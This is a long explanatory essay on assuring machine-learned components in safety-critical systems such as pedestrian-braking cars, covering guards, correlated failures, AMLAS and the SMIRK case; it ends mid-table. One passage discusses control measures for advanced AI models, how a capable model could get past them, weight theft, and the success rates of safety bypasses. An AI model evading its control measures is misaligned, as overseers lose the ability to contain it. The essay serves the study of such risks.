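# Demonstrating the Trustworthiness of Learned Components in AI Systems

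## What it means to trust a system through its learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It includes the trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs. Cars, aircraft, medical scanners and office software now contain learned components, and the people who approve these systems want good reasons to believe they will rarely cause harm. Some engineers and regulators hope to provide those reasons by showing that each learned component deserves trust. Others hold that nobody can show this where failure would be serious, and would rely for safety on conventional parts that check the learned ones.

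### Component, system and setting

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera behind the windscreen sends thirty images a second to a pedestrian detector. The detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on many numbers set during training. For each image, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian", "cyclist") and a score for how well the label fits. Ordinary software joins the boxes from successive images into tracks, works out whether the car is about to hit someone, and applies the brakes if the driver has not.

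In a car that brakes for pedestrians, the detector is the component, and the system is everything that has to work for the car to stop: camera, detector, tracking software, brakes and, on most accounts, the driver. The system's setting includes the street, the weather, the people crossing and the lorry close behind. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour the parts alone do not. A detector on a test bench can neither stop a car nor injure anyone, so stopping short of a pedestrian is a behaviour of the system.

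A system can be untrustworthy even when its learned component scores well on average. Suppose a car's detector misses pedestrians in one image out of ten. If the misses are random, the tracking software fills the gaps and the car stops. If they cluster, and the detector misses a man in dark clothing in every image for three seconds, the car hits him, even though the miss rate over all images may still be one in ten.

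An accident in March 2018 shows how much can go wrong between a system's components. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, then switched between the two for about a second before settling briefly on a bicycle. The software that combined the sensors gave priority to first one and then another, so the tracker never established where she was heading, even though the sensors had detected her for several seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the car used a particularly poor way of combining sensors and that better ones have replaced it.

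DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has built the distinction into its guidance on AI. According to the summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, an assessor can understand how a component's accuracy and robustness affect people only at the level of the system, whose environment includes bystanders who never chose to use it. How much anyone needs to trust a component also depends on its use. A pedestrian detector's misses would matter little if it were used to sort holiday photographs. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) encountered this issue with an experimental autonomous vehicle, and argue in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that nobody can assess how far a technology has to be trusted without a stated vision of what it is for.

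Engineers specify the setting as an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system or component is meant to work (say, dry roads in daylight, below 60 km/h). A device that works well inside its domain can fail outside it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. Inside the domain, the failure rate also depends on how often each condition comes up. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a component meets in use. A car in Bergen and a car in Seville may share a design domain that includes rain, but their profiles differ because it rains more in Bergen, so identical detectors in the two cars will fail at different rates.

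### Trust, trustworthiness and what an outsider can check

Trust is an attitude. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a definition from Jacovi and colleagues, on which trusting someone means expecting them to serve one's interests and accepting that one will be vulnerable if they do not. A driver who glances down at the radio because the car has emergency braking trusts the brake in roughly this sense. Her trust may be misplaced, because a brochure could have produced it whether or not the brake is reliable.

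Trustworthiness is a property of the brake, namely whether it deserves her reliance. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes it as the capability to be worthy of our trust, and as dependent on context, since different systems need different degrees of accuracy or fairness. On that account, somebody has to specify each system's requirements as a set of "contracts".

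A brake can deserve trust without anyone being able to know that it does. Regulators are concerned with demonstrated trustworthiness, a narrower property which also requires evidence that can be checked by someone who did not build the brake. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) makes the same distinction. It models how developers demonstrate trustworthiness, without addressing what trustworthiness is, and uses the single verified claim as its unit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) calls for the outsider to be a third party with no conflict of interest with the AI industry.

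The international definition combines the last two ideas. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", with a note that verifiability includes measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. Read literally, the definition excludes a detector that would never miss a pedestrian if nobody could establish that it wouldn't. The definition is also very broad. ISO/IEC list fifteen characteristics that may matter, from accountability to usability, and let each sector choose among them. The wording dates from a 2019 advisory group. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) report that a fuller standard, ISO/IEC 31303, had become a draft for ballot by October 2026.

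Two research fields use the word "trustworthiness" in other ways, which causes confusion. Engineers of dependable systems treat it as a synonym for "dependability", an umbrella term for properties such as safety, security and reliability, so for them safety is one part of trustworthiness. AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the general property they want and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the first field, find "trustworthy" a little anthropomorphic for a machine and prefer "dependable". This left them free to use "trustworthiness" as a name for the approach they did not take. The name "the trustworthiness perspective" therefore comes from the approach's critics, and people who follow the approach may not see it as a description of their work.

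### Assurance and its levels

Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated bound. The bound distinguishes assurance from general efforts to improve a product. A developer who halves a detector's miss rate has improved the detector, but she has not assured it until she can state the rate and give others good reason to believe it.

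For emergency braking, the claim might be that on dry roads in daylight, below 60 km/h, the system fails to brake for a pedestrian in the car's path at most once in a million occasions. Each time a pedestrian is in the car's path under these conditions is a demand, and the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand is its probability of failure on demand. The claim includes a defined property, a limit on its value, and the conditions under which the limit holds, as ISO/IEC/IEEE expect. A full version would also state how long the claim is valid and how much uncertainty remains.

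An assurance case is the structured argument that supports such a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe its three ingredients. Claims are assertions put forward for general acceptance, usually about a property of the system or of some part of it. Evidence is what justifies them, and may come from the design, the development process, tests, formal analysis or earlier experience. Arguments link the two. "The system brakes for pedestrians" is too large a claim for any single test to settle, so the engineer breaks it into subclaims: the detector finds the pedestrian in time, the tracking software predicts the collision, the brakes respond. She continues until each subclaim is small enough for evidence to bear on it directly. The argument also has to explain why the evidence is relevant. Ten thousand successful trials on a closed track support the detector subclaim only if the track resembles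 the street, and that is a further claim which needs its own support. (How an assessor weighs many pieces of evidence together is a matter for later.)

How low the bound has to be depends on the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby name four levels and give a rough failure rate for each.

| Level of assurance | Failure rate | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | about 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | Reading parcel labels in a depot, where a misread parcel goes to the wrong town |
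| Modest | about 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Screening loan applications |
| Strong | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | Avoiding fatal accidents in airliners and cars |
| Exceptional | about 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | Keeping an artificial general intelligence from threatening human survival |

*Demonstrating the Trustworthiness of Learned Components in AI Systems* gives the examples for the upper two levels. For the lower two, it names only grades in existing standards. These are levels C and D of aviation's five design assurance levels, which rank how rigorously developers must build an item (A is the most critical, E the least), and levels 1 to 3 of a similar scale for industrial safety equipment. The loan example is based on the paper's later remark that some AI systems built for one specific function may need only modest confidence because they pose no immediate, high-rate hazard to life.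 The parcel depot example only illustrates the order of magnitude.

The figure for airliners comes from regulators' requirement that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. A modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The United States has a little over ten road deaths per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would bring the target close to the airliner figure or below it.

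They call all these allocations speculative. The units also matter, because a failure rate per demand can differ enormously from a rate per hour. If a car needed emergency braking once every thousand hours of driving, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per demand would equal 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would make a "modest" brake look "strong".

### How learned components differ from written software

A single line of code might apply the brakes fully if the time to collision is under 1.2 seconds and the driver has not braked. Conventional assurance relies on someone being able to explain to a reviewer which requirement that line serves. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into three tasks: showing that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any code no requirement called for, such as an unused part of a software library, does no harm.

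The detector comes about differently. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer on to the next layer. Before training the weights are random, and so are the boxes. Developers then collect images in which people, or quite often another AI system, have marked every pedestrian. They run an image through the network and compute a loss L, a single number that grows with the difference between the network's boxes and the marked ones. Calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w for every weight w, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

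w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection of images, many times, until the loss stops falling. The result is a file of millions or billions of numbers.

No entry in that file traces to a written requirement. A given weight has its value because that value helped lower the loss, and the network uses the same weight to process pedestrians, lampposts and wet tarmac. Developers train a network because nobody knows how to write a specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The first two checking tasks therefore have no text to compare the weights with, and for the third there is no obvious way to separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that serve none. Developers can still set requirements for the detector as a whole, such as finding a standing adult at 50 metres, but they can't trace those requirements down into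 its workings.

A reviewer can trace the code that does the multiplying as she would any other written software. Even if she establishes that every multiplication is correct, the detector might still miss people in wheelchairs because the training images contained none. The written code can also have faults. When Bloomfield and colleagues analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible-looking weights. Such faults are one reason to count the surrounding processing as part of the learned component.

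Developers of a learned component for driving have to hope that it will work as well on the road as it did on the training images. Generalisation is how well performance on training data carries over to new data from the intended domain. Robustness is how far outputs stay correct when something disturbs the inputs or conditions turn adverse, as when rain streaks the lens. A detector can generalise well to new streets in clear weather but do badly on familiar streets in fog. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that no strong methods exist to guarantee that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones.

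### Assurance credit and the two perspectives

One response is to add a guard, a separate component that checks the learned component's output during operation and steps in when a check fails. In the braking system, this could be a radar with conventionally written software that brakes for any solid object within stopping distance, whatever the detector has reported. The case is simpler for an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can override the learned controller at the boundary. Some guards need learned perception themselves, which raises the same question of trust about the guard.

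Assurance credit is the reliance that a system's assurance case places on the good behaviour of a given component. A little arithmetic makes it concrete. With a guard in place, the car fails to brake only if both parts fail:

P(system fails) = P(detector misses) × P(guard fails, given that the detector has missed)

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁶ failures per demand. If there is no guard, the detector has to meet that target alone, and the case gives it full credit. If engineers have assured the guard to 10⁻⁶ whatever the detector does, the case would hold even if the detector missed everyone, so the detector gets no credit. In between, the case might rely on the detector for 10⁻² and on the guard for 10⁻⁴. The guard's figure has to be its failure rate only on occasions when the detector has already missed, and these may well be harder than average.

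Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives by how much assurance credit the learned components receive. They get full credit under a pure trustworthiness perspective, based on how they were developed, analysed, tested or restricted. Under a pure dependability perspective they get none, and the assurance case rests on guards and layered defences. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum between the two, and grant that both perspectives have merit when done well. Many designs fall in the middle. For example, a first guard may use some machine learning to perceive the road, with a simpler guard behind it, and so on down to one that is conventionally built and assured.

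A design's position on this spectrum is separate from how much of the system is learned, though the two tend to vary together. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a range from systems in which AI handles only perception to systems in which it does everything. The braking system is near the first end. Products that consist of little more than a general-purpose model are near the second. Such a model, for example a large language model, is trained for no single task, and other firms build it into many systems. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as the learned share grows, people rely more on making the AI itself safe and less on using it safely, partly because there is less conventional engineering around it to check it.

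## The argument over whether learned components can earn trust

Bloomfield and Rushby would give learned components little or no assurance credit, mainly for lack of evidence. Even if a pedestrian detector were superb, they would refuse it credit because nobody could show that it was.

1. Critical systems need failure rates so low that testing alone cannot demonstrate them.
2. The remaining confidence has to come from understanding how the critical components work.
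3. Nobody understands learned components well enough for that.
4. So the assurance case should give them little or no credit and should rest on guards that people do understand.

To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by observation alone, engineers would have to watch a system run without failure for over a hundred thousand years. Regulators still certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. They can do so because reviewers examine the design and code until they are confident (95%, say) that no faults remain, which greatly reduces the testing needed to show the same failure rate. Reviewers cannot gain this confidence in a learned component because they cannot trace its weights to requirements, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the images a car might encounter.

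The conclusion predates the current wave of machine learning. Engineers have long had to build critical systems around purchased programs whose origins they could not examine, which they call "software of uncertain pedigree". Bloomfield and Rushby say their methods for AI closely resemble the ones engineers developed for such software.

### How far the premises hold

The claim about testing is hard to dispute at 10⁻⁹, but many learned components do less critical work. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing might be adequate for a system that needs only modest assurance, provided its developers can justify their assumptions about the environment and the software. (The usual AI benchmarks would not qualify, because a statistically valid test draws its cases at random from the operational profile.) They add that it is hard to say which parts of a full assurance case developers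 could omit for such a system.

Even for critical systems, the limits of testing are a reason to give a learned component no more credit than its tests support, but not a reason to give it none. The bound of 10⁻⁹ applies to the whole system. If the other parts can compensate for most of the detector's misses, the case may only need the detector to miss fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred, which testers can check.

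Researchers disagree about how much understanding the argument requires. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to have no gaps in its reasoning and to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that no case for such a car can be deductive, because the car operates in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a deductive case can still explicitly identify the poorly understood parts, which engineers can then monitor in operation or accept as residual risk.

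Conventional practice doesn't always reach this standard either. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that hazard analysis is not an exact science. The American regulator had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and aviation depends on investigating incidents and repairing the faults behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which such repairs make a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even when some are imperfect. So part of the safety record that supports conventional assurance probably comes from repairs made after deployment, and developers of a neural network can correct their product too. Written code still has an advantage, because an engineer who repairs a line can usually work out what else the repair affects, whereas retraining a network may change its output on images unrelated to the fault.

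The claim that nobody understands learned components well enough concerns the current state of research, and mainly large networks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that formal methods can verify small networks, but say the methods fail on networks as large as driving needs, where developers also have no formal specification to verify against. In the longer report, they compare many proofs about networks to automated checks that rule out particular coding errors but fall well short of showing that a program is correct. They also note that researchers have linked clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge this "still some way" from what assurance requires.

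They conclude that assurance of the AI itself is infeasible in most current applications, which leaves room for exceptions. They say that an assurance case by Dong and colleagues already meets many of their demands, although much of its evidence comes from statistical models of the learned components' reliability, and they would also want checks during operation. The argument is therefore most convincing against giving full credit to a large perception network in a system that needs strong assurance. It becomes less convincing as the network gets smaller or the assurance target gets easier to meet.

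### A guard has to perceive too

If learned components contribute little assurance, guards have to provide the rest. Whether they can depends on how much information a guard needs about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby divide that information into a local model, which records the current situation (where the road goes, who is on it), and a domain model, which describes how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking on a wet road. A guard that checks planned actions needs both. Engineers can write a domain model by hand from physics, but the local model is much harder to build.

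The guard for the unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace (a "geofence") needs no learned components, because the local model is little more than the aircraft's own position. A self-driving car's guard has to locate cyclists, and without machine learning, engineers can get only a crude picture from the sensors.

A guard that uses the main system's local model can simulate each planned manoeuvre and veto any that would end in a collision. But if the perception network has missed a cyclist, the model won't include her, and the guard will approve a turn straight into her. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, several published safety layers have this weakness, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules meant to keep a car out of unsafe situations.

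Alternatively, the guard can use the crude picture. Engineers can provide strong assurance for radar-triggered emergency braking within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But cars crash in many other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. The guard also brakes hard, sometimes for no reason, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. The main system must then avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby report a contrary view that the variety of accidents hardly matters in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve by then.

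Designers can sometimes avoid relying on learned components by changing the task. A shuttle bus on its own isolated track needs no sophisticated perception. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) suggest in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that a cable under the road surface could guide a car along its lane with a few lines of ordinary code, though this, like the isolated track, requires rebuilding the road.

A crude guard could also use a little information from the learned system. For example, it may detect an obstacle but need lane information to tell whether the obstacle is in the car's own lane or the next one. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, designers can then no longer assume that the guard is free of faults. The paper proves that the original safety guarantee still holds if the guard's use of the information satisfies an independence condition, which designers have to establish.

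Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a layered design modeled on a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant leaves its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the safety target. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned perception system that detects obstacles without identifying them. Suppose the main system classifies something ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the middle layer, the radar guard would brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer would detect the obstacle earlier and could move the car to another lane. This layer needs only modest assurance because its task is to keep emergency stops rare.

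The best argument for component-level assurance is that a layered design can claim safety only against the hazards its conventional guard covers. In tests, emergency braking did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections, so the passengers' safety there depends on learned perception. If the assurance case gives that perception no credit, it contains no argument about this hazard. Either the car stays away from such intersections, or somebody has to establish how often its perception fails.

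Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They write in the abstract of their report that "both perspectives are needed" for systems such as self-driving cars. In their research agenda, they describe assured perception as a neglected topic and ask for help from the trustworthiness side. They also see a use for component evidence now. A car might have several emergency guards, each for one kind of road, and a small learned component to select among them. They think evidence about the component itself may be adequate for a function that simple.

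### When two parts fail together

If neither a detector nor a learned guard can earn enough trust alone, perhaps the pair can. Suppose each fails once in 10⁴ demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that the guard fails on a tenth of the inputs that defeat the detector. The joint rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵

which is a thousand times worse, with the same two parts.

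An overlap like this doesn't require shared code or a shared mistake. The two parts might, for example, never fail on the 999 images in a thousand that are easy, and each fail independently on a tenth of the hard ones. Each part then fails on 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all images, and both fail on 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. Even if the two development teams have never met, their products fail together because glare and half-hidden people are difficult for any detector.

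The general rule is short. Let θ(x) be the chance that a part fails on input x, the same for both parts, and average over the operational profile:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the figure that independence would give. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that driving comes close to this. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a Cruise robotaxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such a scene. They believe such difficult cases don't become rarer as developers consider more of them.

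Engineers first ran into the problem with ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that the versions fail independently. They ran 27 independently prepared versions of one program on a million inputs each. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but the number of inputs on which more than one failed was "substantially more than expected". Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though they limited this conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-systems engineers, quotes the passage on his blog. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment,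 and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Later work has mostly supported them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test on programs written by AI coding agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This is 3.7 times the expected number, far below the thousandfold difference in the example above. But the factor depends on how failures cluster, so nobody can assume it would be the same for a pair of perception networks.

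Evidence on the networks themselves is thinner. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined how the errors of vision networks correlate, and warns against assuming that errors are independent even when the networks use different sources of data. Its results are preliminary and do not directly apply to the more promising combination of camera, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Researchers are also still developing the measures, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two new ones for groups of detectors that work in parallel.

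Diversity still helps. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others, and reports that diverse systems reduce the probability of failure on demand by one or two orders of magnitude on average. Parts that each fail once in 10⁴ demands would then fail together once in 10⁵ or 10⁶. According to the same notes, it also matters whether the failures are identical. Software can detect the disagreement if one detector reports a lamppost and the other an empty road, but it gets no warning if both miss the lamppost.

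However, an average is weak evidence about any particular pair. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures where the required failure rates are extremely low. To confirm a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸, an engineer would need the enormous test that diversity was supposed to make unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think that engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is missing. Adding a learned guard to a learned component can therefore support a claim that the system's failure rate is lower by perhaps a factor of ten or a hundred, and even that claim needs evidence about how the two parts behave on the same hard inputs.

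### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

In 2025, Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology distinguished "safe AI", which engineers can trust with a safety function, from "safe use of AI", where engineers design the system so that the AI's failures do no serious harm. They also argue that to make an AI assurable, developers have to restrict what it can learn or do, and so give up some of the capability that made it attractive.

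Their proposal starts with a plant that already has a conventional controller and an independent safety system. Engineers add the AI and a monitor, which checks the plant's state in every control cycle and decides whether the AI or the conventional controller acts next. If the AI performs badly, the conventional controller takes over, and the safety system remains available if that fails. A poor AI therefore interrupts the plant's operation rather than causing injuries. The AI can even keep learning while the plant runs, because no safety claim depends on its behaviour.

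In a plant without an independent safety system, more depends on the monitor. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers must then show three things: that the monitor hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Whether they can show this depends on how quickly the process changes. A storage tank that warms over an hour leaves plenty of time for a handover, but a car in traffic often doesn't. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They write that "we are stuck" if engineers use AI for a safety function there and cannot assure it.

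Some people who build or regulate AI products hold similar views. One engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said "I don't trust AI at all" and relied on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. In *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, tells companies that its rules on protective barriers also apply to AI. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to the idea of making AI safe as a technology and urges people to focus on safe applications.

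In October 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby restated the slogans more sharply. They called aligning opaque AI systems an intractable problem and urged policymakers and engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". They argue that large language models have huge numbers of individually rare defects, so further training is bound to miss some.

That is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it does little to justify abandoning it. The same paper calls internal tuning "welcome and necessary", though insufficient, which is in tension with its slogan. It also calls for investment in AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If a checker is itself learned, demonstrating its reliability requires the work that the trustworthiness perspective recommends.

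Developers of general-purpose models have their own reasons to work on the model itself. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares their practice with traditional safety engineering. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model can do wherever people use it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. "Downstream" safety concerns a particular system in its setting. An upstream developer can't base a case on guards in a hospital or a ship, because she doesn't know which of them will use the model. Developers also worry about theft. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, includes measures to stop outsiders from copying a model's weights. A thief who succeeded would have the model without the developer's external filters. The only remaining protection would be what training had put into the weights, and the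 thief could try to train that away.

McDermid and colleagues summarise a further reply, a scheme of safety arguments for advanced models. A developer may argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for the model. The scheme's creators expect developers to rely on different arguments as models become more powerful. If a model became capable enough to get past its control measures, the argument from control would fail, and developers would have to make an argument about the model's own behaviour or not deploy it.

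McDermid and colleagues are doubtful about parts of this scheme. An AI adviser used to check another AI is itself a learned guard, and they expect two models trained on the same data to share limitations. The same could happen when a developer fine-tunes one general-purpose model both to do a job and to check it. They also doubt that the measured failure rates are low enough. Attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeed in tens of per cent of trials in some evaluations, while a safety engineer may need no more than one failure in a million operations.

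Whether such a model is acceptable depends on its use, which the developers' frameworks largely left out when McDermid and colleagues reviewed them in early 2025. The reviewers propose connecting the two kinds of work in a single modular safety case, where findings about a model's weaknesses inform the analysis of each application. For example, a driving model might be known to do worse on roads unlike those in its training data. Whether this would make it dangerous to move the model from France to Germany depends on details such as whether road signs keep the same meaning and size, which an engineer can check only for a particular car and particular roads.

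## From the system's hazards to requirements on the component

Suppose a developer reports that her pedestrian detector finds 96% of the people in a test set. Nobody can tell whether that is good enough until someone has stated how well the detector has to work for the car to be safe. If the car gets twenty usable images of each person and also has radar, 96% may be enough. If it has to decide whether to brake from a single image, it would miss one person in twenty-five. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) puts specification before verification because engineers have to define the behaviour they want before they can check for it. It adds that most conventional processes assume requirements are complete, precise and fixed before the system goes into service.

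The requirement "detect pedestrians" is incomplete and imprecise. It doesn't specify whether a woman pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter, or a man with only his legs visible below a van door counts as a pedestrian. An engineer can decide each case, but the list has no obvious end, and a rule in words still doesn't define which patterns of pixels count. So developers specify the task indirectly, with a set of labelled images and a limit on how often the network's output may differ from the labels. The labels then become part of the specification, so if the labellers skipped everyone sitting at a bus stop, a network that misses seated people will pass.

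Developers also have to decide what counts as finding someone. The usual measure compares the network's box with the labelled one:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area they cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the network's box matches the labelled box exactly, and many teams count a detection as correct from 0.5 upwards. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows an image where the network's box scored only 0.3 and so counted as a false detection, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm had made the labelled box much taller. The network had still found the pedestrian, and braking would have been correct if the car had been on course to hit her.

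### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Conventional assurance involves three checks, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent (that the specification meets the requirements), correctness (that the implementation meets the specification) and innocuity (that anything no requirement called for does no harm).

Engineers can carry out some of the intent task for a neural network. For example, a specification might allow the detector to miss people within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. Whether this is enough for the car to stop depends on braking distances, the tracking software and how many images the car gets, all of which an engineer can study without looking at the network's weights. But Bloomfield and Rushby want intent verified for all circumstances, which they consider infeasible for most learned components because nobody understands in enough detail how they work. A limit on the average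 error rate does not cover all circumstances, because it permits some failures and does not specify which ones.

Engineers can't check the network on every possible image, but they can estimate its error rate from a sample and work out how far to trust that estimate. They can review the conventional code around the network in the usual way.

Innocuity is the hardest of the three. A reviewer who finds an unused function in a software library can delete or isolate it. But a network trained to find pedestrians also gives some response to shop mannequins, reflections and large dogs, and nobody specified those responses or can locate them in the weights. Engineers can only contain them from outside, for instance by restricting the component's outputs or adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

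### The stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out the best-known method for getting from hazards to evidence about a component. The method has six stages, each of which ends in a written argument linking the evidence to a claim. A full application produces 34 documents and data sets. The guidance mainly covers components that developers train on labelled data before deployment. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable, because Hawkins and colleagues hold that safety has no meaning for a component considered alone.

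In the first stage, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component, and write them without mentioning machine learning or any metric. In one example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers may demand less of the learned component if a conventional part provides a backup or a person can step in, though they have to allow for that person's tendency to trust the machine too much. These decisions determine how much assurance the project will need for the component.

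The second stage makes each requirement measurable. For the crossing, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that every box the network draws should be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. That rule covers position but does not cover pedestrians the network misses, so a project needs several such requirements, some for performance and others for robustness to changes in pose, lighting and so on.

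In the third stage, engineers write requirements for the data and then assemble three separate sets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. Developers train and test the model in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the model is tested on the verification data, which must not have influenced training. In the sixth, the component is put into the system and the two are tested together. A bad result at any point can send the project back to an earlier stage, even back to setting the requirements.

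AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to the component are the right ones and relies on the safety case for the whole system to show this. A component can therefore pass every stage even if the hazard analysis missed something. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) describe such a gap for cars driven by a single model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into driving actions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues argue that existing safety cases for learned driving systems, some of which follow AMLAS or related methods, do not address hazards that come from users' instructions. They add the requirement that the car reject dangerous instructions, and analyse nine situations, such as overtaking and turning at an intersection, in which an instruction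 might be dangerous. The specification problem is harder here because whether an instruction like "overtake now" is safe depends on the traffic.

### SMIRK, a worked example

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues, from Swedish research institutes and companies, built it to publish a complete AMLAS safety case, which they released with the code and data. They believe theirs was the first full application of AMLAS by people who had not invented it.

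A radar detects an object ahead and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a neural network (a version of YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters) looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses the image and reconstructs it, and the reconstruction is poor when the object is unlike the training data. A few hand-written rules also reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

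The team's hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team used these hazards to derive limits on the learned component, including the four below. The results come from tests on 208,884 verification images, run by a company that took no part in developing the model.

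| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
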